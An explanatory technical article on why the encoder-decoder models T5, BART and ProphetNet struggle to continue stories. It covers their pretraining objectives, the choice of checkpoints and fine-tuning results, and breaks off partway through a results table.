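# How pretrained encoder-decoder models fail at story continuation: incoherence, changes of tone and offensive text

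## What T5, BART and ProphetNet are and what they were trained to write

T5, BART and ProphetNet are encoder-decoder language models that appeared in 2019 and 2020. Google built T5, Facebook built BART, and researchers at Microsoft and the University of Science and Technology of China built ProphetNet. In each model, a neural network called the encoder processes an input text, and a second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to write a new text. The developers first trained the models on large bodies of general text (pretraining), then on examples of one task at a time (fine-tuning), most often summarising news, translating, or writing questions about a passage.

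Other researchers fine-tuned the same models to continue a story from a given opening. Individual sentences tend to read well, but the same problems tend to recur over a page: events contradict each other, the narrator's voice disappears, the mood changes for no reason, and the text occasionally turns abusive. This is probably partly because pretraining taught the models to repair damaged text, which is a different task from continuing it.

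### How an encoder-decoder model writes

Suppose a story opens like this: *My brother sold the boat on a Tuesday. He told our mother it had sunk in the harbour.* The model receives the opening as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Call that input $x$, and call the continuation $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$. The model gives every possible continuation a probability, built up one token at a time:

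$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is all the output tokens before position $t$. If the continuation begins "She believed him", its probability is the probability of "She" given the opening, times the probability of "believed" given the opening and "She", and so on to the last token. The formula has no term for a plot, or for what the brother did with the money. If the mother later finds the boat at somebody else's mooring, that event has to result from a long series of next-token probabilities.

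Each position in the encoder can draw on the whole input, as Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2020), the paper that introduced T5. The encoder's representation of "boat" can therefore reflect "sunk", which comes eleven tokens later. The decoder can also draw on everything the encoder produced, but within its own output it can use only the tokens already written. A decoder-only model such as GPT-2 treats prompt and output as one sequence and processes the prompt under that same restriction, so its representation of "boat" can't include anything about "sunk". Raffel and colleagues regarded this as a needless limitation wherever a task supplies an input. The encoder-decoder design therefore has an advantage in representing a story's opening, but not in inventing the next event.

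Training raises the probability that the model gives to the tokens of a reference text. It uses *teacher forcing*, which means that at every position the decoder receives the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have produced itself. Suppose the reference is "She believed him", and after "She" the model gives most of its probability to "laughed". Training shifts some of that probability to "believed" and moves to the next position with "She believed" as the preceding text, so the model never has to continue from "She laughed".

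During generation there is no reference text. A program picks a token from the model's predicted distribution, appends it to the output and runs the decoder again, so every choice becomes part of $y_{<t}$ for all later tokens. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) noted in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* that purely random sampling sometimes picks a very unlikely word, and the rest of the text can suffer because the model was not trained on such mistakes. This damage has much more room to spread in a 700-word story than in a three-token output.

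### One opening, three pretraining tasks

T5, BART and ProphetNet all learned from *denoising*, in which software damages a text and the model learns to restore it. Any text will do, and nobody has to label it. The models differ in the kind of damage and in how much the decoder has to write. The story about the boat has twenty tokens, counting each word and each full stop as one.

T5's version is span corruption. Software removes 15% of the tokens, in stretches that average three tokens each, and replaces each stretch with a distinct marker. The decoder writes only the missing stretches, each behind its marker. The 20-token boat story loses one average stretch, say "our mother it", so the decoder writes just those three tokens and their markers. For an input of 512 tokens, the maximum length in T5's pretraining, it writes about 77 missing tokens in about 26 stretches. Raffel and colleagues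 tried many forms of denoising, saw little difference between them in test scores, and recommended choosing by how much computation they required, which favours short outputs. They also mixed labelled examples of translation, summarisation and other tasks into the pretraining of the final T5 models.

Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, corrupted the text more heavily than T5 does. They masked 30% of the tokens in each document, again in stretches averaging three tokens, but replaced each stretch with a single identical mask, so the model has to work out how many tokens are missing. (The lengths come from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, so about one in twenty is zero and the mask hides nothing.) They also shuffled the sentences. The decoder has to write out the complete original in order. For the boat story, that means twenty tokens of output, fourteen of which the encoder has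 already read. BART's decoder therefore learns to produce long runs of connected prose, which T5's does not, but it copies most of what it writes in pretraining from the input.

ProphetNet's training task is closer to T5's. In *ProphetNet*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2020) masked one continuous span in every 64 tokens, covering 15% of them, or nine to ten tokens. In the follow-up, *ProphetNet-X*, Qi, Gong and colleagues (2021) used nine, so a 512-token input had eight masked spans and the decoder had 72 tokens to write. The boat story fills less than a third of a 64-token block. If the block's masked span falls within the story, it could cover "Tuesday. He told our mother it had sunk". ProphetNet's encoder, unlike BART's, gets one position for every missing token. Most of these positions are blank, but a tenth hold a random token and another tenth keep the original.

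| Task | The encoder reads | The decoder writes | Tokens missing from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 pretraining | My brother sold the boat on a Tuesday. He told (gap A) had sunk in the harbour. | (gap A) our mother it (end marker) | 3 of 20 |
| BART pretraining | He told (gap) had sunk in the harbour. My brother (gap) on a Tuesday. | My brother sold the boat on a Tuesday. He told our mother it had sunk in the harbour. | 6 of 20 |
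| ProphetNet pretraining | My brother sold the boat on a (nine blanks) in the harbour. Then the next 44 tokens of the story. | Tuesday. He told our mother it had sunk | 9 of 64 |
| Story continuation | The opening, undamaged | Whatever happens next, from a few sentences to many hundreds of words | All of them |

None of the pretraining tasks in the table trains a model to continue a text at length. In each task, the encoder has normally read the text on both sides of the gap, and a good guess at "our mother it" depends heavily on the later words "had sunk". A continuation has no later text to draw on, and it is much longer than any gap.

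Prefix language modelling, a pretraining task much closer to continuation, existed at the time. It cuts a text at a random point, gives the first part to the encoder and trains the decoder to write the rest. Raffel and colleagues compared it with a form of denoising. Prefix language modelling scored 65.27 against 69.85 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and 77.99 against 80.65 on SQuAD, a question-answering test. The two were level on translation into German. The team chose denoising, which was sensible given what they were measuring. None of the tests involved fiction, however, so the results are no evidence that denoising prepares a model better for stories. Google later retrained some versions of T5 on prefix language modelling.

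Lewis and colleagues trained a small BART and a plain left-to-right language model on the same data, fine-tuned both on several tasks, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts what people wrote. BART did better on news summaries (5.41 against 6.56 on the CNN/DailyMail dataset) and slightly better on dialogue, but worse on ELI5, a dataset of long free-form answers to questions (24.17 against 21.40). They took this as a sign that BART loses its advantage when the input does little to determine the output, and a story opening determines even less about its continuation. ELI5 is also the nearest to open-ended writing of all the tests in the original T5, BART and ProphetNet papers, so the result is some reason to doubt that denoising suits story continuation. It is only one dataset, though, and the full-size BART beat earlier systems on ELI5 when scored by word overlap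 with reference answers.

### ProphetNet's look-ahead

ProphetNet's distinctive feature is the number of tokens that its decoder predicts at once. Qi and colleagues argued that ordinary teacher forcing, with its single step ahead, favours local word combinations, because those are easy to learn, at the expense of dependencies over longer distances. Text from such a model then tends to hold together locally and to lack any larger structure. Their remedy was to train the decoder to predict the next $n$ tokens at each step:

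$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \alpha_j \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T-j} \log p_\theta(y_{t+j} \mid y_{<t}, x) \right), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\gamma^j}{\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i}$$

The $j = 0$ term is the usual next-token loss. The $j = 1$ term penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token after next, with the token in between still hidden. The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes more distant predictions count for less.

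The published model uses $n = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Then

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{1^0}{1^0 + 1^1} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \alpha_1 = \frac{1^1}{1^0 + 1^1} = \frac{1}{2},$$

so the next token and the one after it count equally. In the boat story, once the decoder has "Tuesday. He told our", it has to predict "mother" and also "it", and it has to predict "it" without having "mother" to go on. The loss at that step is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p(\text{mother}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p(\text{it})$, with both probabilities conditioned on the same preceding tokens and the same damaged input. Qi and colleagues also tried $n = 3$ with $\gamma = 0.5$, which gives weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Summaries came out about equally good, and since the version with $n = 2$ trained 15% faster, they kept that.

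During training, ProphetNet learns to predict one token beyond the usual next token. The extra prediction streams share their parameters with the main decoder, and the software switches them off when the model generates text. ProphetNet then produces one token at a time from $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, as T5 and BART do. The extra training can therefore affect a story only through the model's parameters, and measuring that effect would require an experiment on stories.

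### Sizes and original tasks

T5 came in five sizes, with about 60 million, 220 million, 770 million, 2.8 billion and 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The base version of BART has six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. ProphetNet and the large version of BART both have twelve in each, with a width of 1,024. They are larger than the 220-million-parameter T5, which has as many layers but is narrower, and smaller than the 770-million-parameter T5, which has the same width but twice as many layers. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026.

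Raffel and colleagues tested T5 on translation from English into German, French and Romanian, news summarisation, question answering and various classification tasks. Lewis and colleagues tested BART on summarisation, dialogue, question answering and translation from Romanian. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned ProphetNet to summarise news and to write a question that fits a given passage and answer. They limited its CNN/DailyMail summaries to between 45 and 110 tokens. Lewis and colleagues explained that such tasks suit a denoising model because in summarisation and question answering the output reuses information from the input in altered form, much as restoring a damaged text does. When Qi and colleagues surveyed related models, they credited the ability to write stories and continue a given text to GPT, a decoder-only model.

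### Story continuation and its two usual datasets

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) classes translation and summarisation as directed generation, in which the output is a constrained transformation of the input. Story continuation is open-ended generation, in which the input limits what can plausibly come next but still leaves considerable freedom. Using T5, BART or ProphetNet to continue stories therefore moves them from directed to open-ended generation.

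*Wordcraft* (2021), which describes an editor for writing stories with a language model, shows what can happen without retraining. The editor's general-purpose model continued stories without any examples to imitate, since continuing text is the most basic thing an ordinary left-to-right language model learns. But when Meena, a model built for conversation, was given a sentence about an elderly man sitting alone on a dark path, one of its replies was "I don't understand, could you explain?" Meena was trained on chat, so it treated the opening as a remark in a conversation. To get a continuation, the developers had to put the sentence inside an explicit request for the next sentence of a story. By the same logic, T5 or BART would treat an opening with no gaps as a text with nothing to restore.

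Continuing a story also differs from writing one from a premise, though research often treats the two together. *Lost in Stories* (2026) describes generation as starting from a minimal plot set-up, for which the model has to supply consistent characters, rules and causes. In continuation, the model is given a fragment of an actual story and has to preserve its established facts, timeline and character states. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) adds the requirement that the new prose begin after the opening and not repeat it. The target length in its continuation task is 8,800 words, in five units of about 1,760 words each, whereas T5's pretraining inputs were limited to 512 tokens.

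This distinction affects how the output is judged. The premise "a man lies to his mother about a boat" leaves the narrator, tense and mood open, so nearly any competent story will satisfy it. The two-sentence opening fixes a first-person narrator, the past tense, a dry tone, a brother who lies and a boat that is still afloat, and a continuation can get any of these wrong. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, similarly notes that completing a story requires text that is fluent, agrees with common sense and coheres with the given context, while writing a story from scratch is less restrictive.

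Two datasets have supplied most of the stories for this work. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues introduced the first, ROCStories, in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016). They paid online workers to write five-sentence stories about everyday life and approved 49,255 of them. *Incorporating Structured Commonsense Knowledge in Story Completion* (2018) reports that a later release has 98,162 stories for training. Each sentence could have at most 70 characters, and quotations and slang were not allowed. Each story needed a clear beginning and a clear end, with something happening in between. Mostafazadeh and colleagues defined a story as a causally linked set of events with some shared characters, and explicitly did not consider whether it was entertaining.

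One of their example stories begins "Miley was in middle school. She usually got good grades in school." If those two sentences are the opening, the continuation is three sentences long. In the original, Miley cheats in an exam, hides it from her parents and gets grounded for a month. The causal order is tight enough that readers can usually recover it. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues shuffled the sentences of 50 randomly chosen stories and had five workers rearrange each one, the majority answer restored the original order for 86% of them. ROCStories is therefore well suited to finding broken logic, since a continuation can always be compared with a human version whose logic is sound. It is poorly suited to studying loss of voice, because the rules had removed most of what makes one voice differ from another and three short sentences leave little room for the mood to change.

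Fan and colleagues built the WritingPrompts dataset from three years of posts on a Reddit forum where users submit premises and others answer with stories. It contains 303,358 stories, with premises averaging 28.4 words and stories averaging 734.5. The forum asked contributors to avoid general profanity and to take inspiration from the premise without necessarily meeting all its requirements. One premise is just "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest", and the story under it opens with a breeze, old stone and an armoured woman climbing an embankment.

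Such a loose link between premise and story is hard to learn. Fan and colleagues found that the encoder-decoder models of 2018, which had no pretraining of the kind described above, tended to ignore the premise and model stories in general. The factorisation allows this because, although each next token depends on both $y_{<t}$ and $x$, the preceding words usually predict the next word quite well by themselves. The model learns this easy pattern long before it learns the subtler link to the premise. They therefore trained a second model on top of the first, which they kept fixed, so that the second could learn what the first had missed, especially the connection to the premise.

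Strictly speaking, WritingPrompts is a dataset for writing from a premise. Its 97,223 premises have an average of 2.8 stories each in the training set, according to *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024). Some stories are in the first person and others in the third, so a premise alone does not determine who is speaking or in what tone. Testing continuation with this dataset requires giving the model both the premise and the first sentences of a particular story, then comparing its output with the remaining several hundred words of that story.

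## Choosing a version of the model that can continue a text

T5 comes in several versions that share an architecture but differ in training, and some continue a text much more readily than others. Each published set of parameters is called a *checkpoint*. The earliest checkpoints are a poor starting point for story continuation because they were trained largely or entirely to fill short gaps. Developers later trained some of them further to continue text or follow instructions, and since 2025 Google has also built new encoder-decoder models from decoder-only ones.

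### What span corruption leaves behind

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) give the clearest account of the problem in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They discuss T5 1.1, a revision of T5 that Google pretrained on span corruption alone. The first T5's pretraining also included labelled tasks, which gave it some experience of ordinary output. T5 1.1 saw no natural input or output in pretraining, because every input contained markers and every target began with one. If it receives the two sentences about the boat, its first token is therefore more likely to be a marker than "She". Lester et al. thought that fine-tuning would easily overcome this tendency, but that this would be much harder to do with a prompt alone, because a prompt leaves the decoder's parameters unchanged.

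They tested the harder case. In *prompt tuning*, all the model's parameters stay frozen and training adjusts only a short series of vectors, usually 100 of them here, which go in front of the input as if they were tokens. Lester and colleagues did this with all five sizes of T5 1.1, from Small to the 11-billion-parameter XXL, on the eight language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE. There were three conditions:

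- T5 1.1 unchanged.
- T5 1.1 unchanged, but with a marker at the start of every correct answer, so that the answers looked more like pretraining targets.
- T5 1.1 after up to 100,000 further steps of prefix language modelling, a tenth as many steps as the original pretraining.

With the unchanged model, only two of the five sizes, Small and XXL, worked well. Base, Large and XL did worse than Small, and on many tasks they scored 0% because they never learned to produce a valid answer. Their most common errors were copying pieces of the input and writing nothing. Three runs at each size gave similar results, so the failures were not due to chance. Adding the marker hardly helped. After the further training, all five sizes worked reliably, and scores kept rising up to the full 100,000 steps. XXL did well under every condition and gained only modestly from the extra training.

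Copying the opening and stopping at once are failures one would expect from a gap-filling model given a story prompt. But the experiment observed them in frozen models giving short answers to comprehension questions. It is good evidence against prompting an unmodified T5, but provides little evidence about one fine-tuned on stories.

Lester and colleagues also gave the adapted T5 checkpoints the handwritten prompts used with GPT-3, OpenAI's large decoder-only model of 2020. The checkpoints still performed far worse than GPT-3 models of comparable size. The team suggested differences in training data and architecture, and T5's shorter sequences, as possible reasons.

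A summarisation test better shows what happens when the model has to write sentences. In *UL2*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) gave T5 XXL one worked example and asked it to summarise a news article. It scored 0.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a reference summary. The version with continuation training scored 13.3. Both have 11 billion parameters, so size alone was not enough for the original to do well. XXL had worked in Lester's experiment, but there the vectors in front of the input were trained on the task for 30,000 steps, whereas here the model had only one example.

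In *Controlled Text Generation using T5 based Encoder-Decoder Soft Prompt Tuning*, Senadeera and Ive (2022) accepted Lester's reasoning and used the smallest adapted T5, with 60 million parameters, to write film and television reviews. They used the adapted model throughout, so their results don't show how much the adaptation contributed.

### Putting the gap at the end

One way to ask an unmodified T5 for a continuation is to add a gap marker after the last word of the opening. The boat story then becomes a text with a gap after "harbour." and nothing after it. Ippolito, Dugan and colleagues (2022) built on this idea in *The Case for a Single Model*. They wanted a writing tool to use one model both to insert text in the middle of a draft and to continue it at the end.

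Researchers compared T5 1.1 Large, which has about 800 million parameters, with a decoder-only model that has 137 billion. They tested T5 both unmodified and after fine-tuning on web pages from C4, which it had already seen in pretraining. Each training passage had 256 to 512 words, with one stretch of 1 to 64 words missing. One version of the fine-tuning put the gap at a random position, another always put it at the end, and the main version did each half the time. Fine-tuning ran for about 50,000 steps, or 6.4 million passages. The tests used C4 and two story datasets, WritingPrompts and ROCStories, which T5 was not fine-tuned on.

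T5 could learn both jobs, but only if its training included gaps in the middle. These are the perplexities that the fine-tuned versions of T5 Large assigned to the missing human text (lower is better):

| Position of gaps in fine-tuning | WritingPrompts, gap anywhere | WritingPrompts, gap at end | ROCStories, middle sentence | ROCStories, last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 16.11 | 20.16 | 6.41 | 6.84 |
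| Always at the end | 21.35 | 19.90 | 37.08 | 6.79 |
| Half and half | 16.15 | 19.89 | 6.43 | 6.73 |

A model trained only to fill gaps in random places continued text almost as well as one trained only on continuation. The model trained only on continuation was much worse at filling gaps, with a perplexity of 37.08 on the middle sentence of a ROCStories story, against 6.41 for the gap-trained model. This is because continuation is the special case of gap-filling in which no text follows the gap, so training on it alone doesn't teach a model to make a sentence lead into the next one.

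The 137-billion-parameter model was trained only to continue text. Ippolito and colleagues prompted it to fill gaps by giving it three worked examples, but it did poorly. The perplexity of whole WritingPrompts passages was 19.48 with the model's text inserted, compared with 14.08 with T5's text and 12.99 with the original human text. Raters liked the model's insertions better when it saw only the text before the gap and continued from there. Reading only from left to right is also a disadvantage when text follows the gap. These results show only that prompting failed. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to fill gaps, and Ippolito and colleagues acknowledged that a better prompt might exist.

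The human ratings covered 35 WritingPrompts passages with a gap to fill and 35 to continue. Three people rated each example on a five-point slider for how well the new text made sense in its context. The 137-billion-parameter model was rated highest on continuations, and the fine-tuned T5 was rated almost as highly despite being about 170 times smaller. Ratings for the unmodified and fine-tuned T5 were indistinguishable on gaps.

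That is encouraging for T5, but the test was small and the raters often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). More importantly, the missing passages had at most 64 words, so a good rating doesn't guarantee that T5 can write a whole page well.

The result also seems to conflict with Lester's, since both teams used T5 1.1 but only Ippolito's found the unmodified model usable. This is probably because Ippolito and colleagues put a gap in the input, which made the task look like pretraining, while Lester and colleagues added markers only to the answers. Even with the gap, the unmodified model tended to write too little and offered no control over length, which is one reason to fine-tune it.

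### Is it the architecture, the training task or the size?

T5 differs from a GPT-style model in architecture, training task and usually size, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a bad story. Tay and colleagues separated the effects of architecture and training task by training small models from scratch with different combinations of the two, all on the same 32 billion tokens of C4. The encoder-decoder models had 335 million parameters and the decoder-only models had 167 million, because at those sizes they run at similar speeds.

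They then measured how well each model predicted unseen web text. The table gives log perplexity, the average of $-\log p$ over the correct tokens, so lower is better:

| Training task | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary left-to-right prediction | 2.35 | not tested |
| Prefix language modelling | 2.54 | 2.42 |
| Span corruption | 3.62 | 7.23 |
| Half span corruption, half left-to-right | 2.38 | 2.40 |
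| UL2's mixture | 2.34 | 2.55 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities of the encoder-decoder models are

$$e^{7.23} \approx 1{,}380 \quad \text{(span corruption)}, \qquad e^{2.42} \approx 11 \quad \text{(prefix language modelling)}.$$

Put another way, the first model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,380, and the second about 1 in 11, although they have the same architecture and size. With prefix language modelling as the task for both architectures, their scores differ by only 0.12, in favour of the encoder-decoder.

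So the training task is the main cause. The architecture also matters, since span corruption harmed the encoder-decoder far more than the decoder-only model (7.23 against 3.62). But devoting half of the training to left-to-right prediction was enough to undo the damage.

Fine-tuning also closes most of the gap. After fine-tuning on news summaries, the encoder-decoder trained on span corruption scored 31.05 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference, and the one trained on prefix language modelling scored 31.95. Summaries draw on the input much more than stories do, so stories might need more fine-tuning to close the gap as much.

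Tay and colleagues' method, UL2, mixes seven gap-filling tasks. Two are like T5's, with short gaps covering 15% of the text. Four use longer gaps, remove half the text, or both. The seventh, a form of prefix language modelling, removes the end of the text, on average the last quarter. For the boat story, the encoder would read as far as "He told our mother it had" and the decoder would write "sunk in the harbour." Tay and colleagues suspected that short gaps teach a model facts more than fluent writing. In one comparison of otherwise identical mixtures, leaving out the seventh task lowered the score for summaries written after one example from 11.5 to 7.3.

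The same researchers also trained a 20-billion-parameter UL2 model, which scored 25.5 on the summarisation test, compared with 13.3 for the adapted T5 XXL. But UL2 was nearly twice as large and had a different training history, so its higher score can't be attributed entirely to the training mixture.

The case for continuation training is less clear for models that will be fine-tuned on many tasks. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) measured how well models perform tasks without any examples. Models pretrained only on restoring masked text scored close to chance, as Lester's and Tay's results would suggest. But when such models were fine-tuned on many tasks at once, adding continuation training beforehand didn't consistently help, and in most cases it lowered the scores. According to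 the summary of this work in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), an encoder-decoder with span corruption was the best starting point for that kind of fine-tuning. A model that continues text badly at first can therefore still do well after fine-tuning, at least on benchmark tasks.

#### RedLLM

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough comparison of the two architectures, *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, in October 2025. They trained encoder-decoder models, named RedLLM, and decoder-only models at five sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds had modern components and were trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of the same data. The decoder-only models predicted every token in sequences of 2,048. RedLLM used prefix language modelling, in which the model takes the first 1,024 tokens as input and predicts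 the other 1,024, so it had half as many predictions to learn from.

The main measure was the perplexity of 1,024 tokens of human text given the 1,024 before them. This is close to a continuation test, and books were one of the seven sources, but it does not measure the quality of what the model itself would write. Both architectures improved at similar rates as model size increased. At equal parameter counts, the decoder-only models did better but needed about twice the computation to train. At equal training computation, the results were nearly the same, though the best model for a given computation budget was usually decoder-only, especially for larger budgets.

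RedLLM worked better than the decoder-only models on texts much longer than those in its training. The decoder-only models held steady up to about 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, and then got worse quickly, the largest fastest. RedLLM's perplexity rose more smoothly, although it was often the weaker model below 4,000 tokens. An average WritingPrompts story is well under that length, so RedLLM's advantage would matter more for a continuation of 8,800 words, like the one in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*.

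Zhang, Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other. As the text grew longer, the decoder-only models drew less and less on the few tokens just before the current one. This happened less in RedLLM's decoder, which also consistently drew on a small, nearly constant set of input tokens. They thought this might help it retain distant information, but they did not establish the cause. It would be useful to know whether those input tokens include the ones that state facts such as the boat still being afloat.

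They then fine-tuned all the models on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. These are average scores, out of 100, on benchmarks of question answering, reasoning and translation, with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedLLM, before tuning | 18.11 | 18.82 | 19.38 | 19.39 | 20.04 |
| Decoder-only, before tuning | 21.14 | 24.39 | 26.29 | 28.12 | 31.13 |
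| RedLLM, after tuning | 31.23 | 48.55 | 50.19 | 55.61 | 59.69 |
| Decoder-only, after tuning | 29.97 | 43.70 | 53.84 | 54.63 | 58.26 |
| Decoder-only reading the input in both directions, after tuning | 33.73 | 50.12 | 56.15 | 58.07 | 63.03 |

Before fine-tuning, RedLLM was far behind the decoder-only models, and making it larger barely helped. After fine-tuning, it was ahead at every size except 2 billion parameters, and it also ran faster. Much of its lead seems to have come from its encoder reading the input in both directions. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues let the decoder-only models do the same during fine-tuning, those models did better than RedLLM at every size (last row).

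None of these figures measures the quality of a story. Scores on multiple-choice questions don't show whether a continuation keeps the same narrator, and the models always chose the most probable next token, which is a poor way to write fiction. But the comparison does make it hard to argue that an encoder-decoder model's architecture makes it unfit for continuing text.

#### T5Gemma

Another Google team, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), avoided training from scratch. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, they initialized both an encoder and a decoder with the parameters of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, then trained the combined model on up to 2 trillion more tokens. They called the resulting family T5Gemma. In a name like "2B-2B", the first number is the encoder's size and the second is the decoder's.

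After instruction tuning, the 2B-2B model averaged 46.1 on benchmarks, compared with 39.0 for Gemma 2 2B. It has twice as many parameters but needs a similar amount of computation to run. Gemma 2 2B gained much less from another 6 trillion tokens of training, so extra training doesn't fully explain the difference. When the encoder could read only left to right instead of in both directions, the instruction-tuned 2B-2B model scored 4.7 points lower but still beat Gemma 2.

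The T5Gemma experiments don't settle whether prefix language modelling or UL2 is the better training task. In the first T5Gemma, prefix language modelling was usually better for generating text, but it was combined with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's predictions. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *T5Gemma 2*. Their 1B-1B model averaged 39.8 with UL2 and no distillation, and 38.8 with prefix language modelling and distillation. But they used a changed version of UL2, in which about half of the training examples have a single gap covering three quarters of the text, much longer than T5's three-token gaps.

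#### Size

A larger model helps once the training task is suitable. When Ippolito and colleagues repeated their half-and-half fine-tuning with the 3-billion-parameter T5 XL, perplexity on WritingPrompts continuations fell from 19.89 to 16.57. Moving the gaps around in the fine-tuning data had changed it by less than 0.3. If the model is going to be fine-tuned anyway, a larger checkpoint will probably help more than a perfectly chosen training task. But size can't make up for an unsuitable training task when the model will only be prompted, as T5 XXL's score of 0.6 on summaries shows.

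### Which checkpoint to use

**Original checkpoints** are reasonable for anyone who has thousands of stories and intends to fine-tune all the parameters. With T5, it makes sense to keep a gap marker at the end of each opening, because that matches its pretraining. The original checkpoints also suit a tool that must insert passages as well as continue them. Lester's objection applies less to BART, which learned to write out whole texts, than to ProphetNet, which learned to write only short missing spans. The teams discussed here released no continuation-trained version of either model, so the obvious choice for both is the original checkpoint with a good deal of fine-tuning.

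**Continuation-trained T5** is the better default for T5 itself. Google published these checkpoints, labelled "LM-adapted", in all five sizes, so users don't have to run the extra 100,000 training steps themselves. The checkpoints continue an ordinary opening with ordinary text. They are most useful when there are few stories to train on or the parameters must stay frozen. With plenty of data, the benefit may be small. In Ippolito's tests on WritingPrompts, T5 fine-tuned only on continuation did no better than T5 fine-tuned on a mixture of gaps.

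**Instruction-tuned checkpoints**, such as Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, can respond to a plain request to continue a story, so they suit a user who has no training data. They were trained mostly on tasks with short answers. When Tay and colleagues instruction-tuned Flan-UL2, they capped the output at 512 tokens, which is shorter than the average WritingPrompts story. The 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 averaged 49.1 on two reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, against 47.6 for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, so the additional memory it needs brings little improvement on those benchmarks.

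The plain UL2 checkpoint was pretrained on inputs that carry a marker for the kind of gap-filling required, and users can add one of these markers to their prompts. In a small UL2 model, ROUGE-1 scores for summaries ranged from 8.9 to 13.5 depending on the marker, and the continuation marker did not score highest. It is therefore worth testing all three markers, and no marker, when using UL2 for stories. Flan-UL2 doesn't need them, because Tay and colleagues trained the model for another 100,000 steps without markers before instruction tuning.

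**T5Gemma 2** is the strongest candidate for long stories among these encoder-decoder models. It comes in three sizes, 270M-270M, 1B-1B and 4B-4B, and was trained on inputs and outputs of up to 16,000 tokens each, compared with 512 for T5. On a test of finding information in inputs of 32,000 tokens, the 4B-4B model scored 81.7 and the decoder-only Gemma 3 4B scored 66.8. The first T5Gemma scored close to zero, which rules it out for very long openings. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues released only the pretrained models, so users have to fine-tune them themselves. The 9B-2B model in the first T5Gemma family is an odd choice for fiction because its large encoder and small decoder are meant for tasks such as summarisation, where understanding the input matters more than writing.

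A project with no specific reason to use an encoder-decoder should probably start from a decoder-only model. Most development since GPT-3 has gone into that design, so many more checkpoints are available, and all of them were trained from the start to continue text. The main reasons to stay with T5 or BART are to reproduce earlier work, to maintain a system that already depends on them, or to fill gaps in a draft.

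## Fine-tuning on stories and choosing how words are picked

How a model is fine-tuned on stories and how words are picked from its probabilities both have a large effect on what it writes. In a master's thesis at Maastricht University, *Multidomain Story Generation using pre-trained Language Models*, Debets (2022) tested both with small models, including two sizes of T5. The thesis did not cover BART or ProphetNet.

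### Five small models and 9,181 passages

Debets compared five models: T5 Small (60 million parameters), T5 Base (220 million), GPT-2 Small (117 million), GPT-2 Medium (345 million) and GPT-Neo Small (125 million), an open decoder-only model similar to GPT-3. The training text came from 66 old books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Software took one sentence as the prompt and the next 500 tokens as the story, then moved on through the book. This produced 9,481 pairs, 9,181 for training and 300 for testing.

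Debets called the dataset Fairy Tales, though it includes *Moby Dick* and *Sense and Sensibility* as well as Andersen's tales. The passages also stop at 500 tokens, regardless of where that falls in the story, so a model trained on them learns very little about ending one.

Each model continued the 300 fairy-tale test prompts and another 300 from WritingPrompts, both before and after fine-tuning. Debets scored the output with automatic measures:

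- Length is the average number of words per story.
- Grammar is the share of words in which LanguageTool, a rule-based checker, finds no mistake.
- Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- Trigram diversity is the same ratio for three-word sequences. "The boat sank and the boat sank" has five such sequences, four of them different, so it scores 0.8.
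- Word overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of words found in both prompt and story divided by the number found in either. "He sold the boat" and "He sold the car" share three words out of five, which gives 0.6.

Human passages averaged 466 words and had a lexical diversity of 0.086. If this were calculated for each passage, a passage would contain only about 40 different words, so Debets must have counted all 300 stories together. Diversity counted this way falls as the amount of text grows, because common words and phrases recur, and this inflates the scores of models that write very little.

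Before fine-tuning, the T5 models hardly wrote stories. T5 Small averaged 44 words on the fairy-tale prompts and 42 on WritingPrompts, and T5 Base averaged 47 and 37. The GPT models, also before fine-tuning, wrote about 200 words or more. On WritingPrompts, word overlap for the T5 models was about 0.99, so they were mostly repeating the prompt. Lester and colleagues had seen similar copying and empty answers when they used T5 1.1 without changing its parameters.

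These are the results on the fairy-tale prompts, before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Words | Grammar | Trigram diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Small | 44 → 244 | 0.886 → 0.984 | 0.992 → 0.082 |
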